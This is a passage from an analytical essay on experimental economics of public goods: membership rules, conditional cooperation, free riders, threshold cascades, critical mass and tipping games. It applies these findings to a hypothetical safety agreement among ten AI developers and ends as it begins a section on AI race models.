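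Looser rules protect against accidental refusals, just as a lower threshold protects against unreliable contributors. If each developer signs with probability 0.9 regardless of the rule, the expected group total is 7.0 when the rule requires ten signatories, 13.9 when it requires nine and 17.0 when it requires eight. But a looser rule may also make each developer less willing to sign, which could outweigh this protection.

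Gerber and colleagues ran an experiment with 196 students in Hamburg to test which effect is stronger. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player received 20 points per round, and the marginal return was 0.4. In one treatment an institution formed only if all four players joined, and in another it formed if at least three did. In a third, the group first tried for four and, if that failed, tried again with a minimum of three. Members of an institution contributed all their points and, unlike the volunteers in the Amsterdam experiment, could not change their minds after seeing who had joined.

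| Rule | Institution with four members | Institution with three members | No institution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | – | 43% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 9% | 35% | 56% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 35% | 18% | 47% | 12.4 |

The looser rule did not produce more institutions, and average contributions were significantly lower than under the strict one. If all players decided independently and were equally likely to join, each player's chance of joining was about 87 percent under the strict rule but less than 60 percent under the looser one. If it had been 87 percent under both, the looser rule would have produced an institution in 91 percent of rounds.

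Under a strict rule, if one developer of ten refuses, the other nine would still gain by going ahead without it, so they may be tempted to lower the requirement. The third treatment addresses this weakness by allowing a second attempt. Players who knew this were less willing to join at the first, but average contributions were not significantly lower than under the strict rule alone. The fallback did not increase the number of institutions in this experiment.

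More than a third of all rounds under the looser rule ended with three members and one outsider, an outcome that the Amsterdam players usually rejected. The second vote may explain the difference, because volunteers in Amsterdam knew that someone was staying out when they decided whether to go ahead, while players in Hamburg committed themselves before they knew. The Hamburg players were still less likely to join in the round after a three-member institution had formed.

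A rule that an agreement takes effect only once a minimum number have signed also has no consequence for a signatory that leaves later, unless the rule releases the others when membership falls below that minimum. These experiments did not test such withdrawals, because players started afresh in every round.

### Blocking by people who would gain

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let groups of six vote on a membership rule. Each player then decided whether to join and could see how many others had already joined or refused. In half the groups, every contribution increased the public good, so it was best for all six to join. These groups chose a six-member rule in 72 percent of rounds, and when they did, all six joined 95 percent of the time.

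In the other groups, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so it was best for three players to join and three to free ride. These groups chose a three-member rule in 59 of 120 rounds, but met it in only 28 of those 59. Most of the failures were deliberate. In 18 cases, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for the three-member rule. Such a player may have wanted three other players to form the coalition. In the version with equal payoffs, a player who blocked a coalition of three lost 3.5 points, and each of the three free riders lost 13.5. The experiment involved only twelve groups, so the exact rates are less reliable than the contrast between the two conditions.

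The theory of stable coalitions predicts that a group will tolerate any number of free riders as long as its members profit. In the laboratory, one free rider was often enough to stop the others from going ahead, if they had a chance to reconsider. These results suggest that the theory underestimates how likely full participation is and overestimates how likely a partial agreement is.

Groups of four or six are smaller than the ten developers, and group size matters. In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) repeated the Amsterdam experiment online with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. They lowered the marginal return as groups grew, so that an organisation with a given share of the group was equally profitable at every group size.

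| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed organisations that formed | 41% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposals in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Groups with a player who always vetoed almost-full organisations | 42% | 77% | 90% |

An organisation is almost full when at least three-quarters of the group, but not everyone, volunteered to join it. About 20 percent of players voted against every almost-full organisation they had a vote on, and this share did not depend on group size. Larger groups were more likely to contain such a player, and under the unanimity rule one player could block the organisation. If each of nine willing developers had a 20 percent chance of voting this way, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one of them would veto an agreement without the tenth.

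A veto can still be useful if it brings the missing party in. In groups of four, after volunteers rejected an almost-full organisation, a player who had stayed out volunteered in the next round 45 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in groups of eight and twelve. Larger groups also often had more than one holdout, so a veto was more likely to leave them with no organisation at all.

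## How contributors react to a free rider

In the linear game, a contributor that stops because someone else gives nothing is reacting to more than its own payoff. The players in Amsterdam did much the same when they turned down profitable organisations that left one person out. Economists use the term conditional cooperators for people who contribute only when they see or expect enough others to contribute. Such people could turn a single defection into a general collapse, depending on how common they are and how strongly they react.

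### Measuring conditional cooperation

Researchers can look for conditional cooperators by asking people what they expect others to give and checking whether those who expect more also give more. They do, but Gächter points out three problems with this evidence. Experimenters don't control beliefs, which change as a game goes on. A conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others gives nothing, just like a free rider. People may also assume that others will behave as they do, in which case their own plans shape their expectations.

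The strategy method, which Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr applied to public goods in 2001, avoids these problems. Four people play the linear game once, with 20 tokens each. Each player first chooses an ordinary contribution, then fills in a table showing what they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenters pick one player at random. That player's table determines their contribution, and the other three give their ordinary contributions. Any entry in the table may affect a player's earnings, so players have a reason to answer honestly.

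A player whose table contains only zeros is a free rider, and one whose entries rise with the others' average is a conditional cooperator. In the 2001 experiment, about half of the players were conditional cooperators and about a third were free riders. A later experiment by Fischbacher and Gächter found 55 percent conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders. Another 12 percent gave more as the others' average rose to a middle level and less beyond that, and 10 percent fitted no pattern. *One Bad Apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2009) cites two studies that used other methods. One found 35 percent conditional cooperators and 32 percent free riders, and the other found 63 percent and 20 percent.

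In *Conditional Cooperation: Review and Refinement*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications of the 2001 experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. The replications sometimes defined the types differently, so Thöni and Volk reclassified everyone under one scheme. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, and free riding was still frequent. Very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

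Some conditional cooperators respond much more strongly than others. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, put the share of strong conditional cooperators, who match others' contributions almost token for token, at 38.8 percent across earlier studies. They matched others only when doing so raised the group's total payoff, so they were not simply copying.

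If 23 percent of people are free riders, a randomly chosen group of four has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of ten has a 93 percent chance. Contributors in most such groups therefore have to deal with a free rider from the start.

### Why contributions decline

Conditional cooperators tend to give a little less than the average contribution they are responding to. When everyone does this, the average falls each round, and everyone then gives a little less than the new average.

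The ten developers can illustrate this. Suppose that each can adopt any fraction of the safety measure. The conditional cooperators begin by adopting all of it, and from then on they look at what the other nine did in the previous round. If they match that average exactly and f of the ten are free riders, their contributions shrink in every round by the factor (9 − f)/9. If they give only 90 percent of the average, the factor is (9 − f)/10. The table shows how much of the measure each conditional cooperator still adopts in later rounds:

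| Free riders | Exact matching, round 5 | Exact matching, round 10 | 90 percent matching, round 5 | 90 percent matching, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 66% | 39% |
| 1 | 62% | 35% | 41% | 13% |
| 2 | 37% | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% | 13% | 1% |

With exact matching, cooperation lasts indefinitely if there are no free riders, but a single free rider eventually destroys it. By round 5, contributions are 4.4 short of the full ten. The free rider withholds only one of these, and the other developers withhold the remaining 3.4 as they cut back in response to the free rider and to one another.

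Even so, contributions decline gradually, falling by the same percentage in each round, and each additional free rider reduces them by less than the one before. With 90 percent matching, contributions die out even without a free rider. A sudden drop would require contributors that keep giving after a few defections and then stop completely, as in a threshold cascade.

Other evidence supports the view that people are reacting to one another. De Oliveira and colleagues note that contributions rise again when experimenters move the same people into new groups. If the decline came only from people learning that free riding pays, they would begin the new game where they had left off. Fischbacher and Gächter could also predict contributions in a repeated game surprisingly well by combining each player's table with that player's current beliefs. The exceptions were the free riders, who gave more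 than their tables implied.

Free riding also seems to spread steadily in much larger groups. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* reports that the share of people giving nothing rose at a roughly constant rate from round to round.

### Adding selfish players one at a time

In most experiments, chance determines how many free riders a group contains. De Oliveira and colleagues instead built groups with a known number of them. Their 2009 draft describes the procedure:

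1. Volunteers completed the strategy method online. Those who always gave nothing, or next to nothing, counted as selfish, and those who gave more when others gave more counted as conditional cooperators.
2. On a later day, 49 selfish players and 53 conditional cooperators came to the laboratory. They first played a single round without learning the result.
3. The experimenters then formed new groups of three, with zero, one, two or three selfish members. These groups played 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the marginal return was 0.5.
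4. Everyone learned their own type, but only about half of the players learned the types of the others in their group. In every round, players also earned money for accurately predicting what the other two would give.

Average contributions in the first of the 15 rounds were:

| Selfish members out of three | Types known | Types unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
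| 3 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

When players didn't know one another's types, each additional selfish member lowered the average contribution by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 tokens. When they did know, the first selfish member coincided with a fall of 6.9 tokens, the second with a fall of 2.4 and the third with a fall of 0.8. A single known selfish member thus seems to be enough to reduce cooperation sharply, and the draft concludes that conditional cooperators will cooperate fully only if they know their group has no selfish players.

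But the large fall depends on only nine people, who made up the three groups of conditional cooperators that knew their composition. These nine averaged 13.8 tokens in the preliminary round, before they knew anything about the others, while conditional cooperators in the groups that never learned their composition averaged 9.5. The nine may have been unusually generous to begin with. The published version, *One bad apple?* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2014), reports that the results did not depend on whether players knew the types in their group.

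In the draft's data from all 15 rounds, replacing a selfish member with a conditional cooperator raised the group's contributions by about 6 percent of the maximum, with players' expectations held constant. Letting the effect differ between replacements hardly improved the model's fit. In the draft's words, "the impact is gradual rather than all-or-nothing". The 6 percent figure probably understates the total effect, because selfish members also lower the other players' expectations.

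A selfish member can reduce the total both by contributing less and by causing others to cut back. De Oliveira and colleagues found both effects in the published version of their paper. The conditional cooperators gave less when their group included selfish players, and cut back further as the number of selfish players rose.

The first-round averages roughly separate the direct loss from the reaction. If each type gave the same amount in a mixed group as among its own kind, a group with one selfish member would average 12.6 tokens when types were known. The actual average was 9.1, so about half of the fall from 16.0 would be a direct loss and half a reaction. When types were unknown, the same calculation gives 7.8, slightly below the actual 8.3. This makes sense because players who knew nothing about the others had nothing to react to yet.

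The calculation also shows a "reaction" in the preliminary round, when participants had no information to react to. It predicts that groups with two selfish members in the known-types condition would average 9.0 tokens in that round, but they averaged 3.9. Differences between individuals are clearly large enough to produce such gaps, so the even split isn't reliable. The evidence that conditional cooperators cut back is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much of the loss this causes.

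The experiment may also understate the damage that a determined defector would do. Selfish players had entered zeros in their tables, yet in groups made up entirely of such players, they still gave 4 to 6 tokens each in the first round. They also gave more when they expected more from others. A developer that refuses to take any precautions would be a worse free rider than these players.

Contributions declined even in groups without a selfish member. The draft attributes this to disappointment, because players cut their contributions more when others gave less than expected than they raised them when others gave more. But the difference was small. A shortfall of one token lowered a player's next contribution by 0.067 tokens, while an excess of one token raised it by 0.054. The evidence is clearer that conditional cooperators can disappoint one another even when none of them is selfish.

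### Bad examples and good ones

So far, contributors have responded to the average contribution. If they also respond to individual contributions, one defector could do more damage than it does by lowering the average. Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2015), in *Conditioning on what?*, tested this in a one-shot linear game by showing conditional cooperators the others' average contribution, each individual contribution, or both.

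People generally contributed more when they saw others' individual contributions than when they saw only the average, especially if those contributions were similar. The more the contributions varied, the less people were willing to give. Most conditional cooperators still responded mainly to the average, but among the rest, more followed a low contributor than a high one.

Suppose a developer learns how much of the safety measure the other nine have adopted. In one case, all nine have adopted 80 percent of it. In another, eight have adopted 90 percent and one has adopted nothing. The average is 80 percent in both cases, but Hartig and colleagues' results suggest that the developer would adopt less in the second. The difference might be small, since most people follow the average.

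Leaders also seem to lower contributions more easily than they raise them. In *The Integrative Effects of Leading by Example and Follower Traits*, teams contributed an average of 3.99 when their leader set a low example, 6.37 when the example was middling and 8.10 when it was high, compared with 8.14 in a control group. A low example cut contributions by about half, partly because the leader gave little, while a high example made almost no difference.

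*Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) reports four studies of consistent contributors, people who keep contributing whatever the others do. In groups with a consistent contributor, the other members contributed more and cooperated more often. The consistent contributors did not appear to lose by contributing, and they often gained.

According to Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors*, players responded to a consistent contributor even when they didn't know who the other group members were and saw only what they gave. Both competitive and cooperative players responded, and they regarded the consistent contributor as fairer and less self-centred than other members. When consistent contributors emerged naturally in a group, though, the others' generosity may have been part of the reason they kept giving.

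In the ten-developer example, one consistent contributor can stop the decline. Suppose that one developer is a free rider, another always adopts the whole measure, and the other eight match the average of the rest exactly. The eight settle at half the measure, instead of sinking towards nothing. More generally, with g consistent contributors and f free riders, the others settle at

g/(g + f)

A developer can also gain by contributing consistently. With one consistent contributor and one free rider, contributions add up to five, so each developer receives 1.5 and the consistent contributor nets 0.5 after subtracting its own contribution of 1. If it matched the others instead, contributions would eventually fall to zero, and so would its payoff. With two free riders, the consistent contributor would only break even, and with three it would lose 0.25. With one free rider, if the other eight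 developers matched only 90 percent of what others contribute, each of the eight would settle at a third of the measure and the consistent contributor would net only 0.1.

These numbers are based on the assumption that people follow good examples as readily as bad ones, which Hartig and colleagues' results cast doubt on. Their game lasted one round, so nobody could establish a record. A high contribution may look naive or accidental the first time and become persuasive only when the same party repeats it after others have defected. This could explain why the two sets of results differ, but neither experiment tested it directly.

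Contributors' reactions may also depend on what they see of others' contributions. In the large-group experiment, full contributions increased most when players saw how many others had contributed everything but not the average contribution. The increase may have been temporary.

People can also react as if their group had a free rider when it doesn't. Grund, Harbring and Thommes (2016), in *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games*, studied groups of four over two sets of ten rounds. In some groups, three members stayed together for the first set while the fourth changed every round, and then all four stayed together for the second set. These groups gave less once their membership was permanent, whereas other kinds of group gave more.

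The three old members started the second set by giving less than the newcomer did, and they also cooperated less well with one another, so the newcomer was not to blame. Additional sessions indicated that the old members blamed the first set's low contributions on the people who had passed through the group, although the constant turnover was a better explanation. Grund and colleagues found that the right information could prevent this mistake.

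### Would companies react in the same way?

Conditional cooperation also occurs outside the laboratory. Gächter describes a field experiment at the University of Zurich, where students can donate to two funds for other students when they register. Frey and Meier told 1,000 students that 64 percent of others had donated in the past, and another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Both figures were true but came from different periods. Students who saw the higher figure were more likely to donate. In a New Zealand museum, visitors gave more when a transparent donation box already contained money.

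The participants in these experiments were individuals deciding about small sums. The donations in Zurich were 7 and 5 Swiss francs, and players in the study by de Oliveira and colleagues earned $17.58 on average. AI developers are companies with boards, investors and public reputations, and precautions may take them months of work. None of these experiments shows how companies behave, but some findings depend less than others on who is deciding.

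The share of each type is the experimental finding least likely to apply to AI developers, and there is no good reason to expect 23 percent of them to be free riders. Ten developers are not a random sample of people, and many people shape each developer's decisions. A company may behave like a conditional cooperator under one chief executive and like a free rider under the next.

Resentment probably also matters less for companies. A student in an experiment can turn down a few dollars to avoid being taken advantage of, but directors who dropped a useful precaution to spite a rival would have trouble explaining the decision to investors. If the precaution also protects the company, it has a reason to keep it whether or not the rival behaves fairly.

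Companies could still tend to match what others do even if they felt no resentment. Managers have to justify spending money on testing, which is easier if competitors do the same. A company may treat its rivals' practices as evidence of what is necessary, or of what courts and regulators will expect. Competition for customers also pushes companies to match each other.

A low contributor could also have more influence than a high one among AI developers. Anyone in a company who wants to relax a safety policy can point to the laxest competitor, even if the average competitor is careful. Developers are few and well known, so a single holdout is hard to overlook. Hartig and colleagues' results suggest that publishing each company's record would still help overall, but less if the records varied widely.

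Cooperation might decline differently among AI developers than among laboratory players, who usually see results after every round and know when the game will end. Developers revise their safety policies less often, have no known final round, and may not find out about a rival's lapse for months, so their cooperation could last longer. But if an investigation revealed several old lapses at once, companies might have to lower their expectations suddenly, and the decline could look abrupt rather than gradual.

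Developers can also explain their actions, which players in these games generally could not. A company that misses a testing deadline can say why and give a new date. Cooperators let one another down even in groups with no selfish members, so being able to tell a delay from a defection could prevent some of the decline in contributions. But free riders could also use explanations as excuses, unless someone could check them.

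Consistent contributors might have more influence among companies than among students. A company can publish its policy and show that it has kept to it for years, even when rivals wavered, so its record is easier to see than an anonymous player's. Weber and Murnighan's finding that consistency costs nothing is less likely to hold for companies. Nobody in their games could fall behind in a market, but a developer that keeps testing while others rush ahead might eventually lack the money or standing to set an example.

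If an agreement admits a developer with a poor reputation, the existing members might cut their own contributions because they expect it to free ride, even if it never does. Grund and colleagues' results suggest that the members might then trust one another less as well. Evidence of the newcomer's past behavior would probably help more than its signature.

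## Cascades and critical mass

Cooperation can collapse suddenly if contributors tolerate a few defections and then quit. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how to calculate where such a process ends if we know the point at which each person would change course.

### One person's threshold

Granovetter's models apply when people choose between two actions and the costs or benefits of each depend on how many others choose it. His main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, so someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone.

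Imagine 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with a single rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

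To find the outcome for any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the thresholds become more spread out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold hasn't changed.

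A chain in which each person sets off exactly one more is easy to break. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 percent contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent contain one person who starts and nobody who would follow, so more than half produce at most one rioter. Granovetter also simulated crowds with the original 100 thresholds in which people gave extra weight to what their friends did, and the most common result was a single rioter.

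### The cascade in reverse

People can also drop out because others have, which Granovetter calls a reverse bandwagon. Here, a developer's threshold is the number of defections at which it quits. Suppose one of the ten developers defects for its own reasons, and the other nine have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Each defection then triggers the next, and the whole agreement unravels. If the least tolerant of the nine had a threshold of 2 instead of 1, no one else would quit.

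The table shows how many developers end up defecting when one, two or three of them defect independently:

| Defections at which the other nine would quit | Average threshold | One initial defector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All at 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| All at 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

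When all nine would quit at three defections, the agreement survives two defections but collapses at the third. These developers are less tolerant on average than those in the first row, whose agreement does not survive even one defection. The first and last rows have the same average threshold but opposite outcomes. The outcome depends on how the thresholds are distributed, especially on whether there is a gap among the lowest ones.

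If each of the nine thresholds were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, one defector would bring down the whole agreement about 26 percent of the time. About 35 percent of the time, no one else would defect. In the remaining cases, the cascade would stop partway.

A developer that never quits can create a gap in the sequence of thresholds, but how many developers keep contributing depends on where that gap falls. In the first row, if the developer with a threshold of four defections never quits, the cascade stops there and six developers keep contributing. If the developer with a threshold of nine is the one that never quits, it ends up as the only contributor.

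### Why thresholds are hard to know in advance

Granovetter warns that thresholds are difficult to measure with confidence before people act. They also depend on the situation, so a person's threshold may differ from one riot to the next. Researchers can estimate thresholds by recording the order in which people act and looking for characteristics that predict it.

He describes a test of this method by Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages began using family planning. Dozier estimated what determined thresholds in 18 of the villages, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. The threshold model did worse than standard methods when Dozier's estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained slightly more than half. But some of the characteristics he used could not have been measured beforehand, so this was not a true forecast.

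Threshold models can predict norm change accurately in the laboratory. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, correctly predicted whether a norm would change in 96 percent of their experimental societies. Participants weighed the benefit of breaking with a norm against the cost of not conforming, both of which experimenters can control. Nobody has comparable information about AI developers, or enough earlier agreements to estimate their thresholds. Even a developer's own directors may not know how many defections they would accept until they have to decide.

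An agreement's survival is also poor evidence of its members' thresholds. If it has lasted for years, its members may tolerate defections, or they may not know about them.

### Committed minorities

A critical mass is the number of adopters beyond which others follow without further inducement. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known estimate of its size, based on a test of whether a small, determined minority could change a convention that everyone else had accepted.

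The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In each of five pairs of groups, confederates made up less than 25 percent of one group and at least 25 percent of the other. By the end, an average of 6 percent of the ordinary players in the groups with smaller minorities were using the new name. In all five groups with larger minorities, most ordinary players adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25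 percent. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had one more confederate than the minority that failed.

A player who expects to meet the old name more often than the new one should keep using the old one, so the finding that 25 percent is enough needs explaining. Centola and colleagues explain it with a model in which players choose the name that would have earned them most in their recent encounters. A memory of about 12 encounters fitted the players' behaviour well.

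If 25 percent of the group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, a player has only about a 1.4 percent chance of having met the new name in most of the last 12 encounters. But a player who switches as a result exposes others to the new name, which makes further switches more likely. With a minority of 15 percent, such majorities are about twenty times rarer, and the few players who switch usually switch back before they can lead anyone else to do so. In the model, the critical mass for large populations is 24.3 percent.

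Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to be a universal value, and later work supports them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with AI language models as the players, mostly in groups of 24. The critical mass ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and which of two names the group had started with. The models tended to favour one name as they interacted, even when they had shown no preference at first. Replacing the favoured name took a larger committed group, and one model's groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed group.

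A review by Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, found critical masses between 10 and 43 percent, with an average near 25 percent. This average covers only cases in which a majority eventually adopted the new behaviour, and the review notes that some groups never tip. The average also measures the share of adopters when adoption was accelerating fastest, which is not necessarily the size of the committed minority that began the change. It therefore supports Centola's figure less than it appears to.

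### Why the percentage does not carry over

The players in the naming experiment had quite different incentives from AI developers, so its threshold of a quarter doesn't support the conclusion that a safety commitment among ten developers can survive two defectors but not three.

Choosing a name is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the others. In Ashery and colleagues' version, players earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. When everyone else uses the old name, a player who switches alone earns 150 points less per round. Switching earns more only if more than half of the player's partners use the new name. By contrast, a developer that defects in the linear game gains 0.7 even if everyone else contributes.

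In a naming game, a committed minority bears losses until enough others join it. Below the critical mass, the convention recovers because converts have a reason to return to it. In a public goods game, defectors gain from the start and nothing in the payoffs brings them back, so a few of them can be more dangerous than an equally small minority in a naming game. They can also be less dangerous, because in the linear game a contributor has no additional reason to quit when someone else does.

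Participants in the experiment also saw less of each other's behavior than developers in a safety commitment would. They met anonymous partners one at a time, and chance encounters drove the change, whereas ten well-known developers can all watch the same defector.

When a new behaviour requires sacrifice, the outcome also depends on how people feel about inequality. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a threshold model of such behaviour, in which the same intervention can start a cascade, do very little or cause a backlash. A cascade is more likely if adoption requires little sacrifice and many people dislike being better off than others. It is less likely if adoption requires a large sacrifice and people care mostly about themselves or dislike falling behind. AI developers that fear losing ground to a rival seem closer to the second case.

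### Critical mass in collective action

*A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) applied the idea to public goods. The critical mass is a group of people who contribute when typical members would not, often because they have more resources or care more about the good. What happens next depends on whether each contribution adds more or less to the good than the one before.

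If each contribution adds less than the one before, the critical mass may provide some of the good while everyone else enjoys it for free. If each adds more than the one before, the early contributors bear the burden of starting, and their contributions can make it worthwhile for others to join. Getting started is difficult in this case because the first contributions achieve so little.

For example, suppose each of the ten developers receives 0.1k² when k of them adopt the safety measure. The first adoption adds 0.1 to what each developer receives, the fifth adds 0.9, the sixth 1.1 and the tenth 1.9. The measure costs 1, so a developer gains by adopting it only if at least five others have done so. Once six have adopted it, the remaining four have a growing incentive to follow.

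The same numbers determine how many defections the agreement can survive. After four defections, each of the six remaining contributors still receives 1.1 from its own contribution, so it has no reason to quit, and the defectors would gain by returning. After a fifth, each remaining contributor gets back only 0.9 and would gain by quitting. A defector would still gain by returning, but if a contributor quits first, the agreement unravels.

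In this case the payoffs create the thresholds, and all ten developers have the same one. Granovetter's approach is more general because thresholds can differ and can have any cause, but it doesn't show whether a cascade leaves people better off. The payoffs do show this, since each developer nets 9 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does.

### Choosing between tipping and cooperating

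Parties can sometimes choose rules that give a public goods game a tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people would make that choice when it required giving up the best possible outcome. A working-paper version, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), describes the experiment in detail.

Students in Magdeburg played in groups of five. Each player could contribute or defect, and the group voted on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game. In the dilemma, everyone benefited from every contribution. In the tipping game, only contributors did. Some groups could choose a tipping game in which contributing cost the same as in the dilemma, while others could choose only a version in which it cost two tokens more. The payoffs, in tokens worth €0.10 each, were:

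| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dilemma: defect | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tipping game, same cost: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Tipping game, higher cost: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Either tipping game: defect | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the dilemma, a player always earns 3 tokens more by defecting. In the same-cost tipping game, a player earns more by contributing if at least two others contribute, and in the higher-cost game if at least three others do. Once that many contribute, everyone has an incentive to contribute, unlike in a threshold game, where extra contributions are wasted.

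If all five players are contributing in the higher-cost game and one defects, the other four have no reason to follow, because each gets 6 by staying and 5 by quitting. If a second player defects, the remaining three each get only 4 by staying, so they have a reason to quit. In the same-cost game, it takes three defections to give the remaining contributors a reason to quit.

Each group voted four times and played the chosen game for five rounds after each vote. Everyone could see how the others had voted. Twenty groups chose between the dilemma and the same-cost tipping game. Eleven chose the tipping game at the first vote, the other nine switched to it at the second, and none switched back. In the first five rounds, groups in the tipping game contributed 99 percent of the time and earned an average of 9.8 tokens per round, compared with 21 percent and 6.1 tokens for groups in the dilemma.

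Another twenty groups could choose only between the dilemma and the higher-cost tipping game. They were much more reluctant to leave the dilemma:

| Vote | Groups choosing the tipping game | Contributions in the tipping game | Contributions in the dilemma | Average payoff in the tipping game | Average payoff in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 39% | – | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 24% | 7.2 | 6.2 |
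| 3 | 20% | 90% | 26% | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 45% | 94% | 10% | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Ten of the twenty groups never tried the tipping game. The dilemma offered 10 tokens each if everybody contributed, compared with 8 in the tipping game, and these groups kept hoping for the better outcome. One player recommended the dilemma to future participants and wished them "a more cooperative group than the one I had". Groups that had cooperated more in the dilemma were more likely to choose it again.

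Because groups chose their own game, those that switched might have done well in either. To check this, Barrett and Dannenberg compared players who had voted for the dilemma. In the last five rounds, those whose groups outvoted them averaged 7.3 tokens, while those who got their way averaged 5.6. This makes it more likely that the game caused the difference, though the two sets of players still belonged to different groups.

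Another twenty groups had to play both games before they could vote. Five of them failed to reach full cooperation in the higher-cost tipping game, and none of those five chose it later. No group that had voted for the game failed in this way, probably because players could see from the votes that others intended to contribute. A tipping point protects cooperation only after a group has passed it, and a group that starts below it stays there just as firmly.

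### How much reaches the defectors

The difference between the two games comes down to how much of the benefit defectors receive. Suppose each contribution returns b to a contributor but only α to a defector, and contributing costs c. When m others contribute, contributing rather than defecting gains a party

b − c + (b − α)m

In the linear game, α equals b, so the last term is zero. If α is smaller than b, contributing becomes more attractive as more parties do it, and a tipping point is possible.

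In the ten-developer example, b is 0.3 and c is 1. The number of defectors the agreement can survive then depends on how much of the benefit reaches them:

| Share of the benefit that reaches defectors | Other contributors needed to make contributing worthwhile | Defections before contributors would gain by quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 8 | 2 |
| 80% or more | More than 9 | Contributors would always gain by quitting |

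Barrett and Dannenberg see the history of oil pollution at sea as an example of changing the game. For more than fifty years, governments tried to limit what tankers discharged, an approach that was cheaper in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s they turned to a standard for the ships, requiring tankers to keep oil separate from ballast water. Ports could turn away tankers that didn't meet the standard, so meeting it became more worthwhile for shipowners as more ports adopted it. Nearly all tankers now comply.

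Some AI safety measures could work the same way. Developers could share reports of dangerous failures only with companies that submit their own, and a common testing format becomes more useful to each company as more auditors and customers adopt it. But delaying a dangerous release lowers the risk of catastrophe for every developer, including those that do nothing to reduce it. If a commitment includes both kinds of measure, developers may keep exchanging reports and using the common testing format after they stop delaying dangerous releases.

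## What a defector gains in a race, and why its position matters

A defector in the linear game gains only what it saves by not contributing. In a race, it can also take revenue from slower rivals and perhaps beat them to a lasting lead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that compete to be the first to dominate a field with AI.

A safe company needs W rounds to finish the race. In each round it pays c for precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe company pays nothing and advances s steps (s > 1). Companies earn a benefit in every round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, which companies share if they tie. An unsafe company may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings.

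### What defecting earns in one round

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, restate the payoffs for a race with any number of companies. If k of N companies are safe, then in each round

a safe company earns b/(k + s(N − k)) − c

an unsafe company earns sb/(k + s(N − k))
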